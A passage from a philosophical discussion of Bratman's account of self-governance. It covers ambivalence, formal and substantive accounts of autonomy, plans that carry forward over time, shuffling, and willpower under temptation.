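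Brunero finds this puzzling because Frankfurt never explains what is bad about ambivalence in such cases, unless it is the supposed irrationality that Brunero disputes. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence can even add to a person's well-being. Brunero recounts an example of Greenspan's that makes this plausible. A woman loses the post of department chair to a good friend. She is happy for him because he deserves the post and hoped for it, but unhappy because she wanted it herself. To become wholehearted, she would have to care less about either her friend or her own hopes, and it is hard to see how that would improve her life.

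Ambivalence may look worse than it is because some people handle it badly. David Velleman made this point about Sigmund Freud's patient the Rat Man, arguing that the man's neurosis came largely from how he dealt with his mixed feelings rather than from the feelings themselves.

Brunero suggests a more modest view, on which wholeheartedness is valuable for its own sake but only under certain conditions. Some hedonists similarly think that pleasure is good in itself, but that a sadist's pleasure in someone else's pain has no value. Someone who takes this view of wholeheartedness can deny that Sally would be better off in any respect if she stopped caring about the charities.

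The same distinction applies to self-governance. The swindler with steady plans governs himself very well. If self-governance is valuable unconditionally, it is one good thing about him, although the harm he does outweighs it. If it is valuable only when the agent's ends are decent, there is nothing good about it in his case. The second view seems more natural, since it would be strange to tell his victims that his self-governance was at least one good thing about him.

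But the second verdict is a problem for Bratman's argument about coherence. If self-governance is always worth something, the would-be poisoner has some reason to make his intentions coherent, either by buying the poison or by giving up the murder. If self-governance is worth something only when the agent's ends are decent, he gains nothing of value by buying the poison, so his reason to govern himself supports only giving up the murder. That sounds right about murder, but it is very close to the sceptics' view that the only thing wrong with him is what he intends.

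Bratman could treat decent ends as one of the "normal conditions" for having a reason to be coherent, as he does with freedom from compulsion. He would then have to admit that many wicked but capable planners have no reason of self-governance to make their plans work. He could accept this, as he does for the compulsive smoker, but sceptics could then cite many more such cases.

### A coherent life with a worthless end

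An end can also be harmless but not worth much. Colin writes down the number of every lorry that passes his house. He has turned down a promotion and stopped seeing his friends because they interfered with this, and he has a firm policy of giving such things no weight. He does not especially enjoy recording the numbers, but he has thought about it carefully and it is what he cares about.

In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) calls an account of autonomy *formal* if it puts no limits on what people can autonomously choose and does not require them to be able to recognise real values or reasons. A formal account can still require coherence, reflection, or freedom from manipulation. Knutzen finds in Bratman the idea that whether an agent treats a consideration as a reason depends on the role it plays in the agent's psychology, and he classes this account as formal.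 On a purely formal account, Colin is as autonomous as anyone.

Parents commonly want their children to grow up autonomous, and most people think they have reason to promote autonomy in themselves and others. Knutzen doubts that formal accounts of autonomy can explain why, because it is not obvious that anyone should want their children to endorse their own desires on reflection, whatever those desires are. He allows that a defender of formal accounts might eventually explain it.

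Philip Pettit and Michael Smith proposed replacing the ideal of autonomy, or self-rule, with "orthonomy", or right rule. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, illustrates their complaint about autonomy with someone who wants to be moved by a desire to become a missionary. This higher-order desire may come from a whim, muddled thinking, or pressure from a religious community. If he brings the rest of his desires into line with it, he achieves a kind of harmony, but he could have done so just as well by dropping the higher-order desire.

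Kolodny's objection that coherence is mere tidiness can also be raised against self-governance. If governing oneself is just being controlled by a coherent set of attitudes, someone who sees no value in coherence may see none in self-governance either.

Bratman's defenders can reply that Colin not only has attitudes that fit together but also runs his own life, which may be worth something even if he runs it badly. Suppose that a hypnotist replaces Colin's concern for lorries with a passion for botany. Most people would object, even though botany is a better way to spend a life, but they may object only because the hypnotist wrongs Colin. If a bicycle accident had caused the same change, it would be much less clear that Colin had lost anything worth having. The hypnotist case therefore gives little support to the view that his old way of governing himself was valuable.

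### Responsiveness to reasons

Knutzen and O'Shea would both change the definition of autonomy to require that an agent be able to recognise and respond to the reasons there really are. This makes it easier to explain why parents want autonomy for their children. Parents want their children to have worthwhile options and to be able to see what makes those options worthwhile. If Colin can't see any point in friendship, he is not fully autonomous on this definition, so his life does not show that autonomy can be worthless.

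Knutzen also defends this view by considering the effects of ignorance. In one example, Tal wants to help his sick friend Daphne but gives her poison because someone has mislabelled the medicine. Michael McKenna thinks Tal acts autonomously, because he follows his own principle of trying to help those who suffer. Knutzen replies that Tal's real concern is to help Daphne, not merely to try, and that his ignorance has deprived him of control over whether he helps her. He then asks why ignorance about values should be any different. A smoker who knows that cigarettes may kill her but does not know that this is a reason to avoid them seems as ignorant as one who has never heard of the danger.

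Tal's ignorance of the facts makes him fail by his own standards, because he wants Daphne to get better, whereas the smoker who does not see why her health matters may not be failing at anything she cares about. A formal account can therefore say that facts matter to autonomy because they bear on the agent's own ends, without saying the same about values. Knutzen might answer that people generally want their ends to be worth pursuing, so ignorance about values also keeps them from something they care about. That is true of most people, but not of Colin if he does not care whether lorries are worth counting.

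Knutzen also discusses a difficulty about whether autonomy is the *ability* to respond to reasons or requires actually responding to them. If the ability is enough, Colin may have it and never use it, and an unused ability does not seem very valuable. If autonomy requires actually responding to reasons, nobody can make a bad choice autonomously, and it is hard to explain why others should usually leave us to make our own mistakes.

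Knutzen has two answers. One is that the ability is valuable as an opportunity, because it makes people responsible for their lives and gives them the chance to live well. The other, which draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green, is that there are two ideals of freedom. People are free in one sense when they are responsible for their choices and in another when they choose well. We have reason to respect the first and, especially, to promote the second. Knutzen likes both answers, but neither shows that self-rule is valuable apart from what people do with it. The value of an opportunity normally depends on what it is an opportunity for, and the value of choosing well may come mostly from the quality of the choice rather than from the person having made it.

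The revised definition also has a drawback. John Christman, who defends a formal account, objects that if autonomy requires people to respond to reasons that hold independently of their own attitudes, it is no longer really self-government. O'Shea calls this the problem of the missing self. An agent whose own standpoint guides everything it does may still not count as autonomous, because that standpoint is mistaken.

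O'Shea's first reply is that even Christman requires some rationality, since he excludes people with manifestly inconsistent beliefs or desires. Mill, too, thought that we could stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge without really infringing his liberty, if there was no time to warn him. But his reason was that the man does not want to fall into the river. This supports the formal account, since the danger matters because of what the man himself wants.

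His second reply is better. A reason's authority may come from outside a person, but she recognises it with her own ability, and using that ability is not like obeying somebody else. When a woman sees that her friend needs help and helps him, nobody else is controlling her will. O'Shea adds, following the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, that reason can also be tyrannical. Someone who always has to force herself to do what she knows she should is only partly self-governing, so her feelings and habits need to agree with her reasons too.

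This shows that responding to reasons can be a form of self-government, but not that Colin fails to govern himself. He plainly seems to govern himself, and it is simpler to say that he does but that his self-government has little or no value. The conditional view allows this, and it explains why autonomy is usually worth having without implying that everyone with foolish ends lacks it. It also keeps Bratman's account of what self-governance is, though it makes the value of self-governance depend on something besides structure.

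### Autonomy without policies

De Mello Ribeiro objects that agents can be autonomous without self-governing policies. If he is right, any value autonomy has may not depend on the structure that Bratman describes. Nina, for example, has looked after her brother since his stroke. She does it because she loves him, and she has never settled how much weight to give his needs when she deliberates. If there is something good about living by what matters to her, she does not need a policy to have it. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* defends a similar view, on which people are autonomous when their actions come from their substantive commitments, and no procedure of rational reflection can make them autonomous.

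De Mello Ribeiro also sees a tension between Bratman's idea that autonomy involves agency that extends over time and his idea that the demands of consistency, coherence and stability are essential to autonomy. Nina's love seems to connect the years of her life as well as any policy could, but love is not subject to those demands in the way that plans are.

Bratman can give up the claim that everyone needs such policies and keep his argument about coherence. Nina has to plan in order to look after her brother. If she intends to get him to the hospital by nine and knows she must set an alarm to do so, but does not intend to set one, her love is not guiding what she does that evening. Her love can govern her conduct only if her intentions are coherent, even though the love is not an intention.

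### The right to decide for oneself

When people say that autonomy is valuable, they often mean that people have a right to it. Darwall distinguishes the right from the value with the case of a middle-aged woman who is staying with her parents. They think she should eat her broccoli. Suppose they are correct that she would be better off if they pressed her to eat it, even taking into account how important making her own decisions is to her well-being. They still should not press her, because what she eats is up to her, and pressing her would fail to respect that. If she were a small child, they could properly decide by her welfare alone.

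The right also differs from the idea that autonomy is good and there should be more of it. Suppose that if you interfere with one person's choices, someone else will be shocked to see it and leave a third person alone. Exactly one person will be interfered with whatever you do. If all that matters is how much autonomy there is, you have no reason on balance to hold back. But the first person has a claim against you, which gives you a reason not to interfere with her.

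People believe that autonomy matters in large part because of cases like these, in which somebody overrides another person's choices. These cases do not support Bratman's premise, because a right to decide gives other people reasons to leave you alone but does not give you a reason to govern yourself. The woman at her parents' table might have no settled view about vegetables and refuse the broccoli on a whim, and her parents should still respect her refusal. Similarly, hypnotising Colin is wrong perhaps because nobody else has the authority to choose his ends, even if he would lose nothing of value by changing them.

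### Value and valuing

Even if self-governance is good for its own sake, at least when an agent's ends are decent, it does not follow that a rational agent must care about it. Someone who agrees that playing the oboe is worthwhile but never takes it up has made no mistake. As Bratman acknowledges in a note to *Rational Planning Agency*, there are more good things than anyone can pursue, so a thing's value does not by itself require an agent to make it an end.

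Darwall makes a related distinction between the value a thing has and its value *to* someone. He thinks that everyone has a reason to promote his children's welfare, but that his devotion to them gives him further reasons that other people lack. Similarly, someone who cares about governing his own life has reasons to do so beyond any that come from its being good. A person who only agrees that it is good lacks those further reasons, and his attitudes may be coherent without them.

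Unlike playing the oboe, governing oneself doesn't require setting aside time, because people can do it in whatever else they do. This makes self-governance easier to care about, but it doesn't make indifference to it irrational. Martin could agree that the man who chose his own job and flat has something good that Martin lacks, and still say yes to whatever turns up. Bratman has to appeal to something besides the value of self-governance to show that Martin is under any rational pressure to care about it. He starts from the fact that even Martin makes plans, such as getting to the pitch by seven on Tuesdays.

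## How an agent governs itself over time

Martin needs most of an hour to get to the pitch by seven. He has to leave work promptly, find his boots and catch a bus, and none of these steps would make much sense if he weren't planning to play. Most of what people do intentionally is part of some longer activity like this, so a theory of self-governance should explain what it is to govern an activity over time as well as a single choice.

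Bratman thinks that governing oneself over a period requires governing oneself at each relevant time along the way, but he denies the simple proposal that this is enough. A "time" here is usually a short interval in which the agent's basic concerns and plans stay the same and it does not reconsider them.

### Ulysses and Sartre's pupil

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has himself tied to the mast before his ship comes within earshot. He sails past unharmed, but while the Sirens sing he would go to them if the ropes didn't hold him. Bratman concludes that Ulysses successfully manages his later conduct but does not govern himself throughout the voyage, because he prevented his later choice from affecting what he did.

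Ulysses need not be irrational. Bratman thinks that self-governance over time partly consists in governing oneself along the way, whereas the nearest parallel in planning is a norm of rationality. When Anna plans on Monday to see the dentist on Thursday, she has to suppose that it will be rationally permissible for her to go on Thursday.

A case from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946) shows why governing oneself at each time is not enough. In it, a former pupil of Sartre's had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. His elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother lived only for him. If he stayed, he could be sure of helping her, but he would help no one else. If he left for England, he would serve a much larger cause, but he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or end up filling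 in forms in an office.

In Bratman's continuation of the story, the young man first decides to stay with his mother. Later, though he has learned nothing new and still cannot compare the two options, he reconsiders and decides to fight. Bratman counts him as governing himself on both occasions, since each time he acts on one of his basic values. Switching plans like this, when neither option is better and nothing relevant has changed, is called *shuffling*. Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less fully over the whole period by shuffling than he would have by sticking with his first decision.

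The problem comes from Broome's *Are intentions reasons?* (2001), which holds that people must carry out their intentions unless they repudiate them, but that they may repudiate them without a reason. On that view, the young man may be perfectly rational when he changes his mind. Bratman's claim instead concerns how far the young man governs himself, and it would take a further argument to show that he is irrational.

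### Plans that carry forward

According to Bratman, the young man's choices are not connected in the right way. Anna's intentions about the dentist refer forward and back to one another, and her decisions later in the week carry Monday's plan forward by filling in its details. On Bratman's *plan-theoretic model*, a planning agent governs itself over time when it governs itself at the relevant times and its plans connect those times in this way. The young man's second decision replaces his first rather than carrying it forward.

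The model allows people to change their plans. Bratman imagines a law student who changes her focus from criminal law to tort law. If new information gives her what she sees as conclusive reason to change, sticking with criminal law would be mere stubbornness, and she would not be governing herself by doing so. Her larger plan to earn a law degree survives the change and still connects what she does from one year to the next.

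The young man might similarly say that he planned all along to take his duties of loyalty seriously, and that both decisions fit that plan. Bratman grants that such a plan would give him some self-governance over time. But he would have had more if he had kept his more specific plan instead of shuffling, and he could have kept it without ever acting against his standpoint. Self-governance over time is therefore a matter of degree.

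Governing oneself over time also requires a planned activity to govern. Bratman says that when someone spontaneously scratches an itch, the question of whether she is governing herself over time does not clearly arise. By the same reasoning, Martin may govern himself from Tuesday afternoon until the final whistle though he has never planned the larger course of his life.

### The settling argument

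Bratman gives two arguments for the model. The first starts from what intentions are for:

1. Part of the function of prior intentions is to settle practical questions in a way that supports the connections typical of planned activity.
2. The connections involved in a planning agent's self-governance over time come from its plans performing their functions as time passes.
3. So those connections are the ones typical of planned activity.

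Premise 2 adapts an idea from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. He observed that the psychological continuity on which Lockean theories rely is just mental states functioning over time as states of their kind do. A memory, for instance, lasts and informs later beliefs. Nothing further has to hold the person together. Bratman thinks that plans similarly hold a planning agent's activity together by functioning as plans ordinarily do. If Bratman is right, the function of the young man's first decision was to settle whether to stay, and his shuffling kept it from doing so.

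Premise 1 is open to a challenge that Bratman traces to Ferrero's *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (2012). Perhaps intentions function to support these connections only *as long as the agent judges that the considerations on balance strongly favour the plan*. The young man never judged that they strongly favoured staying, so on this view his intention does not fail in its function when he drops it.

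Ferrero limits the function in this way because making a plan usually changes the merits of the options. Suppose that Wednesday and Thursday were equally good days for Anna to see the dentist. Once she has booked an appointment for Thursday and arranged the morning off, Thursday is the better day. She can stick with it because it is better, without needing a norm against shuffling. Such a norm makes a difference only when the options remain tied after the agent has made a plan and begun to act on it. But in those cases planning has had none of its usual effects, and Ferrero sees no point in insisting that the intention must still settle the matter. An agent who stays with the plan only because of the effort already spent on it commits the sunk-cost fallacy.

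Ferrero agrees that someone who shuffles constantly will waste much effort, and that this might eventually threaten self-governance over time. He therefore accepts that a general policy of sticking to one's plans may be sensible. But such a policy allows exceptions, whereas Bratman wants sticking to one's plan to matter on each occasion. Setiya's complaint about rule worship applies here too.

Bratman might reply that settling is most useful when the reasons are tied, because the agent has no other basis for acting. That is true, but it shows only that the young man has to choose. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) asks why a choice that was arbitrary when someone made it should bind him later. If other plans have come to depend on the choice, he has a reason to keep it that has nothing to do with shuffling. If nothing depends on it, the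 function of intentions seems a weak basis for saying that he governs himself less by dropping it. Bratman concedes that the settling argument is not conclusive.

### Acting together with oneself

Bratman's second argument compares one person at different times with several people who act together. Edward McClennen, among others, had made a similar comparison, looking for the terms of a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman objects that the earlier self cannot take part in a bargain, because it is no longer there to respond when the later self keeps or breaks its side. He claims that the structure of acting together has a counterpart within a single life, but denies that there are literally two agents.

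Bratman takes the structure from his own theory of shared agency. Two neighbours could each paint half of the fence between their gardens without acting together, if each just happened to be out there with a brush. On his account, they act together if their intentions and beliefs fit together in certain ways and lead them to paint the fence as they intend.

He illustrates the individual case with an interview. Suppose a woman expects to be asked that evening why she left her last job. She will have little time to think then, so at lunch (t1) she decides to answer frankly and works out an opening sentence. At the interview (t2), she is asked the question and answers as planned.

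| Condition | Two neighbours | One person at t1 and t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they paint the fence partly by way of the other's intention to do so, as well as their own. | At t1 she intends to answer frankly by way of her intention at t2. At t2 she intends to do so as a way of following through on her intention at t1. |
| Mutual responsiveness | Each intends that they respond to one another as they carry out their intentions. | At t1 she intends her later answer to fit what she has in mind now. At t2 she intends it to fit what she had in mind then. |
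| Meshing sub-plans | Each intends that their more detailed plans, such as those about colour and hours, can succeed together. | At both times she intends the opening sentence from t1 to fit with the details she adds at t2. |
| Interdependence | Each correctly believes that neither would keep the intention if the other dropped it. | Her intention at t1 depends on her expecting to have it at t2. At t2 she may know that she has it only because she formed it at t1. |
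| Expected success | Each believes that if they both keep their intentions, they will paint the fence. | At both times she believes that if her intention lasts, she will answer frankly. |
| Openness | All of this is out in the open between them. | At both times she is in a position to know all of this about herself. |

These intentions are mostly implicit, since people preparing for an interview don't think about how their intentions fit together. But the woman expects to still have the intention in the evening and to act on it then, rather than expecting her lunchtime decision to make her speak directly.

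The match is only partial. If one neighbour begins to paint faster, the other can speed up, and the first can respond to that in turn. The woman at the interview can respond to what she decided at lunch, but nothing she does there can affect what she did at lunch. At lunch she can respond only to what she *expects* to do later. This weakens interdependence most, because her earlier intention depends on a prediction about the later one and would have been the same even if the prediction had turned out false.

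Bratman points out that some shared activities have the same limitation. When several generations build a cathedral, the masons who lay the foundations can anticipate the people who will add the roof a century later and leave them something to build on, but cannot respond to them. It still seems natural to say that the generations built the cathedral together, so one-way causation does not undermine the comparison.

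If the comparison holds, it supports the plan-theoretic model without relying on premise 1 of the settling argument. Someone who carries a plan through acts "together" with herself at other times, and Bratman thinks this helps explain why self-governance over time matters to people. When the young man shuffles, his intention to leave for England does not interlock with his earlier intention to stay, so he is like a neighbour who agrees to paint the fence and then mends his roof instead.

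But Bratman offers his conditions as *sufficient* for a robust kind of shared agency, and allows that people may act together in weaker ways without meeting them. Meeting the corresponding conditions in one's own life may therefore be enough for a robust unity over time, but it does not follow that someone who fails to meet them has lost anything essential to self-governance. Bratman presents his use of these strong conditions as a conjecture.

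The young man also differs from the unreliable neighbour. When the neighbour leaves, the other person still intends that they paint the fence together, but when the young man changes his mind, nobody is left with the intention to stay. If his mother is counting on him, he has let *her* down, and her reliance on him is a reason to stay that Ferrero can recognise too.

### Whether the past self gives orders

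Someone who keeps to a plan can seem to be obeying an earlier self. Nefsky and Tenenbaum give an example in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. At breakfast you decide to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon you walk to the restaurant and order one. If you simply follow the breakfast decision, your earlier self seems to be in charge, but if you act only on what you judge best at noon, there was no point in deciding at breakfast.

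A solution has to explain how a decision can be effective without being manipulative. In Ferrero's terms, the decision should guide you at noon, not goad you as a penalty for changing your mind would. Nor should it work like a lit fuse, setting off the action without your exercising any control when the time comes.

Several philosophers have argued that a decision puts rational pressure on the later self. David Velleman thinks it gives you a new reason to do what you decided. Sarah Paul, who focuses on choices between options that are equally good or cannot be compared, thinks that each time you drop a decision, you gain evidence that your decisions do not determine what you will do. This makes it harder to rely on them when you need to, for example when cooperating with other people. Ferrero thinks that a decision can give you a reason not to reopen the question. If you decided at breakfast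 what to have for lunch, and at noon you are no better placed to think about it and can expect to reach the same conclusion, you do not need to reconsider.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum reject all three answers. On Velleman's and Paul's accounts, you seem to eat the burrito partly to protect your powers as an agent, although you chose it because it would be delicious. Ferrero's account makes following your own decision too much like taking an expert's advice, and it fits few ordinary cases. At noon you are probably a better judge of what you would enjoy for lunch than you were at breakfast, and there is nothing wrong with reconsidering on the way.

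They also argue that rational pressure can be used to manipulate someone. Suppose you plan to clean your whole house today, and a neighbour who wants her laundry done scatters it over your floor and blocks the doors so you cannot remove it. To be means-end coherent, you must now either wash her clothes or give up your plan. She has used a requirement of rationality to manipulate you. Similarly, if an earlier self really were a threat to your autonomy, it would not be harmless just because it worked through your rationality.

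This also counts against using one of Bratman's norms to solve the puzzle. In 2012 he proposed that it is irrational to abandon an intention when the time comes to act if you have been confident all along that your grounds adequately support it. Nefsky and Tenenbaum note that he did not offer the norm as a solution, but they think it would fail as one.

They themselves see no puzzle. You are having the burrito because you decided to, and nobody else is involved. They argue that the puzzle depends on two incompatible pictures of an agent. When we say that someone forms an intention to carry out later herself, we picture her as one agent who lasts from breakfast to lunch. But the breakfast decision looks like an order only if we treat the person at breakfast and the person at noon as different agents. Without the second picture, acting on an earlier decision is no more mysterious than acting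 on one you have just made. You might have changed your mind if you had thought about lunch again, but someone who decides to bake a cake right away might also have decided otherwise if she had thought for longer.

This view also explains why Ulysses' case is different. Nefsky and Tenenbaum describe someone who gives away all her ice cream so that she will eat fruit that evening. When she eats the fruit, she is acting on a new intention, formed because there is no ice cream. Her earlier decision has worked only by changing her situation. Ulysses' earlier decision likewise works through the ropes, and he is not acting on it while the Sirens sing.

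Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, thinks that being the same person makes the influence of a past decision *harder* to understand. If you would drop your plan after thinking about it again, the view you would reach is also yours, so it is odd that an earlier view should take precedence over it. Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, raises a related worry that a person can be estranged from her past and may see no reason to give up control to an earlier self merely because it came first.

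Nefsky and Tenenbaum can reply that if you actually change your mind, you are free to act on your new view, and that if you don't, the old intention is still your own. That seems right about whose decision you are carrying out. It does not explain why you should carry it out when you could just as well do something else, but they do not claim that it does, and they allow that some other argument may support a norm of sticking to one's decisions.

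### What is left of the case against shuffling

Bratman can accept most of this. He agrees that there is only one agent, and his talk of acting together with oneself is a metaphor. His model explains what self-governance over time consists in and does not depend on the puzzle about past selves. If there is no puzzle, he loses one possible argument for a norm of stability but keeps the model.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum's stronger objection to him concerns shuffling. They imagine a customer who thinks a red shirt and a blue one are equally good. She asks for the red, then the blue, then the red again, and finally the blue. She is indecisive, but she acts from this single point of view throughout. They think nothing important changes if she puts the red shirt on hold, goes for lunch, and switches to the blue when she comes back.

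They apply the same reasoning to the comparison with shared agency. They doubt that one person's intentions at different times interlock at all, since she may keep a single intention from lunch until the evening. Bratman can fairly reply that a lasting intention can also include, at least implicitly, the idea that she will act by way of it later. Their second point is harder to answer. Even if the comparison holds, there is only one agent, and if her practical perspective supports both options equally all along, they see no reason to think her self-governance breaks down when she switches. Tenenbaum has since raised wider doubts in *On self-governance over time* (2021).

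Bratman's model implies that the customer governs herself a little less than if she had stuck with the red shirt. Bratman can say that the loss is trivial because the activity is, but the implication is also doubtful when the stakes are high. Suppose the young man decides on Monday night to stay, tells nobody, changes his mind on Tuesday morning, and fights until the end of the war. He seems to have governed himself very well, and the decision he dropped on Tuesday hardly detracts from that.

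Suppose that he changes his mind every few days until the war is over. He has acted on one of his own values each time, but he has not followed either for long enough to help his mother or reach England. It is much more plausible that this man has failed to govern himself over time. But Ferrero can explain the failure without Bratman's model, because the young man has let down both his mother and his country, and he cares about both. The examples therefore support a case against shuffling in general better than one against every individual switch.

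Both examples assume that the young man cares only about his mother and his country. If he also cares about governing his own life over time, he may no longer view the two options alike once he has decided to stay, because only staying would follow through on his decision. Bratman thinks that the standpoint of a planning agent who governs itself over time normally includes this concern, and he argues for this mainly from cases of temptation.

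## How a planning agent could come to value its self-governance

We can see what this concern adds by starting with an agent that lacks it, along with most of the rest of a human mind. The philosopher Paul Grice recommended this method in 1974. He proposed constructing imaginary creatures, one type after another, and comparing each with real ones. When a creature falls short, the theorist should "go back to the drawing-board", in Grice's words from *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)*. *Before meaning* retraces Grice's sequence, which starts with simple organisms and adds psychological processes that help them survive. Bratman credits Grice with the strategy in a note to *Rational Planning Agency*, and we can rebuild Bratman's theory the same way, in four stages.

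### Four creatures

The first creature has beliefs and desires but can't make plans. It always does what it most wants at the moment. It can think about its future actions only by predicting them, as it might predict rain.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives an example of what an agent loses if she can only predict her later choices. A woman on her coffee break would most like to watch one episode of a television show and then go back to work. She would rather watch none than two, because two would leave her work undone. But she knows that after one episode she will want a second, and that afterwards she will wish she had stopped at one. If she can only predict what she will do, she expects one episode to lead to two, so she watches none. Yet before, during and after the break, she prefers watching one episode to none.

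The second creature can make plans. It can decide now what it will do later, so on Monday it can arrange a meeting for Thursday without first predicting what it will feel like doing that day. The woman on her break could decide to stop after one episode, and if she can rely on that decision, she can watch one.

The third creature also has policies. Without them, it would have to resolve the conflict between television and work anew every afternoon. It might also have no settled way of weighing the two, since it can think both worthwhile without knowing how much each should count. Policies about these weights settle how much each counts, and a creature with such policies has values as well as wants.

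In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) doubts that policies of this kind are really the agent's own. A professor who goes along with her department's resolution to ignore candidates' strengths in history, while still thinking that those strengths matter, is pretending that they don't. Someone who adopts a policy for himself merely because he needs some policy or other may be pretending too. The worry is most serious when a policy conflicts with what the agent believes. But Sartre's pupil thinks that his mother matters, so he needn't pretend when he puts her first. His policy goes beyond his beliefs only in how much weight it gives her.

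The fourth creature cares non-instrumentally about governing its own life. Why anyone would add this concern is less obvious. A creature that settles its future conduct already has a stake in its own decisions, because on Monday it relies on itself to act on Thursday. But it could regard its reliability as merely useful, and Setiya pointed out that what is useful in general need not be useful every time. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, accepts that pragmatic reasons for being a planning agent don't fully explain the force of the plan norms in a particular case. To justify the fourth stage, he needs something that a planning agent can do only with this concern, and his main candidate is willpower.

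### The party

In Bratman's example, someone (call her Helen) knows that she will be tempted to drink heavily at a party tonight. This morning she thinks, in light of what matters to her, that this would be a bad idea, so she resolves to have only one glass. She also knows that at the party her evaluation will shift, so that more wine will seem the better choice. If she drinks more, her evaluation will shift back tomorrow and she will regret it.

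At nine o'clock, Helen really does think it would be better to have more wine. In this she differs from Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug against his own stand. She hasn't learned anything new since the morning, and she isn't acting under compulsion.

If she sticks to one glass, she acts against her evaluation at the time, which is normally a failure of self-governance. She then also fails to govern herself over the whole day, because that requires governing herself at each relevant time. If she drinks more, she acts in line with her present evaluation, but she abandons her plan for no new reason and so breaks the connections on which self-governance over time depends. Either way, she doesn't clearly govern herself over the day.

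This is hard to accept, because keeping a resolution despite temptation seems to be one of the best examples of self-governance. Either it is not an example, or Helen's standpoint at nine o'clock includes more than her evaluation of the wine.

Some temptations do not raise this puzzle. *How Temptation Works* (2024) argues that people can give in to temptation without revising a decision, because the decision may not specify exactly what they must do to keep it. If a friend keeps topping up Helen's first glass, she might drink a lot without deciding to have a second. Bratman is concerned with cases in which Helen changes her mind about what is better.

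### Rival explanations of willpower

Helen could protect her resolve with a side bet. If she bets a friend £100 this morning that she will stop at one glass, the prospect of losing the money may make stopping seem better to her at the party. Unlike Ulysses' ropes, the bet leaves the choice to her, so she can govern herself throughout. Bratman treats this as a version of the *snowball effect*, in which early steps in a plan, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, give someone new reasons to continue. He agrees that such effects do a lot to keep plans stable, but he also wants to explain how people can govern themselves when they keep a resolution without having bet anything.

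Another suggestion is that Helen should not reconsider. Deliberating takes time, and a party is a poor place to do it. Richard Holton, who has developed this idea, thinks that temptation often distorts people's judgement, and that a resolution includes a second-order intention that blocks the distortion. Alida Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second-order intention as easily as the first-order one. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) similarly argues that even independent reasons for the second-order intention will not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. Bratman objects that people often do reconsider, and some of them still keep their resolutions.

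Perhaps the usefulness of stable plans still favours the resolve after Helen has reconsidered. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) thought that this usefulness supports a presumption in favour of the earlier decision, but that a clear present preference for something else normally overrides the presumption. Keeping a policy regardless of such a preference would be "policy worship", which is similar to the rule worship that Setiya complains about.

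David Gauthier defended a stronger view, that an action is rational if it follows from the best overall strategy for making decisions. On this view, when the first episode ends, the woman on her coffee break should compare keeping her resolution with never having made one. Without the resolution, she would have watched nothing. Even now she prefers one episode to none, so she should stop at one.

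*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* replies that, judged by her preferences at that moment, the best strategy would let her watch two. Gauthier originally applied this reasoning to two farmers who would each gain by helping with the other's harvest. Their preferences stay the same throughout, so each can use them to compare strategies. In a case of temptation, her preferences change, which changes how she ranks the strategies. If some deeper standard stayed the same and favoured one episode, she could appeal to it directly, without an argument about strategies.

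Helen might instead try to make her judgements consistent over time. At the party she knows that tonight's view differs from the one she held this morning and the one she will hold tomorrow, so she could treat it as the exception and revise it. Bratman objects that at nine o'clock she thinks the other two views are mistaken, so it is unclear why she should move towards them. Wanting constant opinions for their own sake would be another kind of tidiness.

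That dismisses the idea a little too quickly. If Helen has been to many parties, she may have learned that her judgement about wine is worst when wine is in front of her, which would be a reason to distrust it. But that reason would be just as good if she had made no resolution. Smoothing therefore doesn't explain how the *resolution* helps her govern herself. It also can't help Sartre's pupil stick with his first choice, because his view of his two options never changes.

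A bolder idea is that her resolution, rather than her present evaluation, determines where she stands. In 2005 Bratman defended this for someone with a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner, because a second would spoil the evening's work. The policy organises conduct over many evenings, whereas a preference for a second glass "just this once" concerns only the present evening. Since Bratman thinks that attitudes represent where an agent stands largely because they tie together her life over time, the policy seems to represent this better than the preference does. He later decided that this argument was not general enough. Helen, for example, has decided about only one evening. If her standpoint contains nothing relevant except that decision and her present evaluation, it is hard to explain why the decision should take priority.

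Bratman therefore looks for a third element in Helen's standpoint, an end that favours following through. Jordan Howard Sobel had suggested that an agent might put "a premium on steadfastness", and Wlodek Rabinowicz that her preferences might be influenced by the plan she had already chosen. Such an end would give Helen something in her present standpoint that favoured stopping at one glass. But Bratman thinks a bare concern with sticking to plans would again be a concern with tidiness, and he doesn't want self-governance to depend on that.

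Thomas Kelly proposed an end that is easier to sympathise with, that of keeping one's past efforts from having been in vain. A novelist who has worked on a book for ten years may reasonably want to finish it partly so that those years will have led to something. Bratman accepts that this can be sensible, but it applies to too few cases. Helen, who made her decision over breakfast, has put in no effort that could turn out to be in vain.

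### The end of governing oneself over time

Bratman's proposal is that Helen cares non-instrumentally about governing her own conduct over time. He calls this an *end of diachronic self-governance*, "diachronic" meaning over time. He reaches it by an inference to the best explanation, which goes roughly like this:

1. People sometimes govern themselves, both at the time and over time, by keeping a resolution when their evaluation has shifted against it.
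2. They can do this only if their standpoint at the time supports keeping the resolution.
3. An end of governing themselves over time would supply this support, whereas the rival explanations cover too few cases, leave out the resolution, or rely on mere tidiness.
4. So the standpoint of a planning agent who governs itself over time normally includes this end.

Like Sobel's premium on steadfastness, this end favours following through, but Bratman thinks it is "worth wanting" in a way that tidiness is not. It applies more widely than Kelly's end, because Helen need not have spent anything on her plan. It also explains what the resolution contributes, since without the resolution she would have no earlier plan to carry forward by stopping at one glass.

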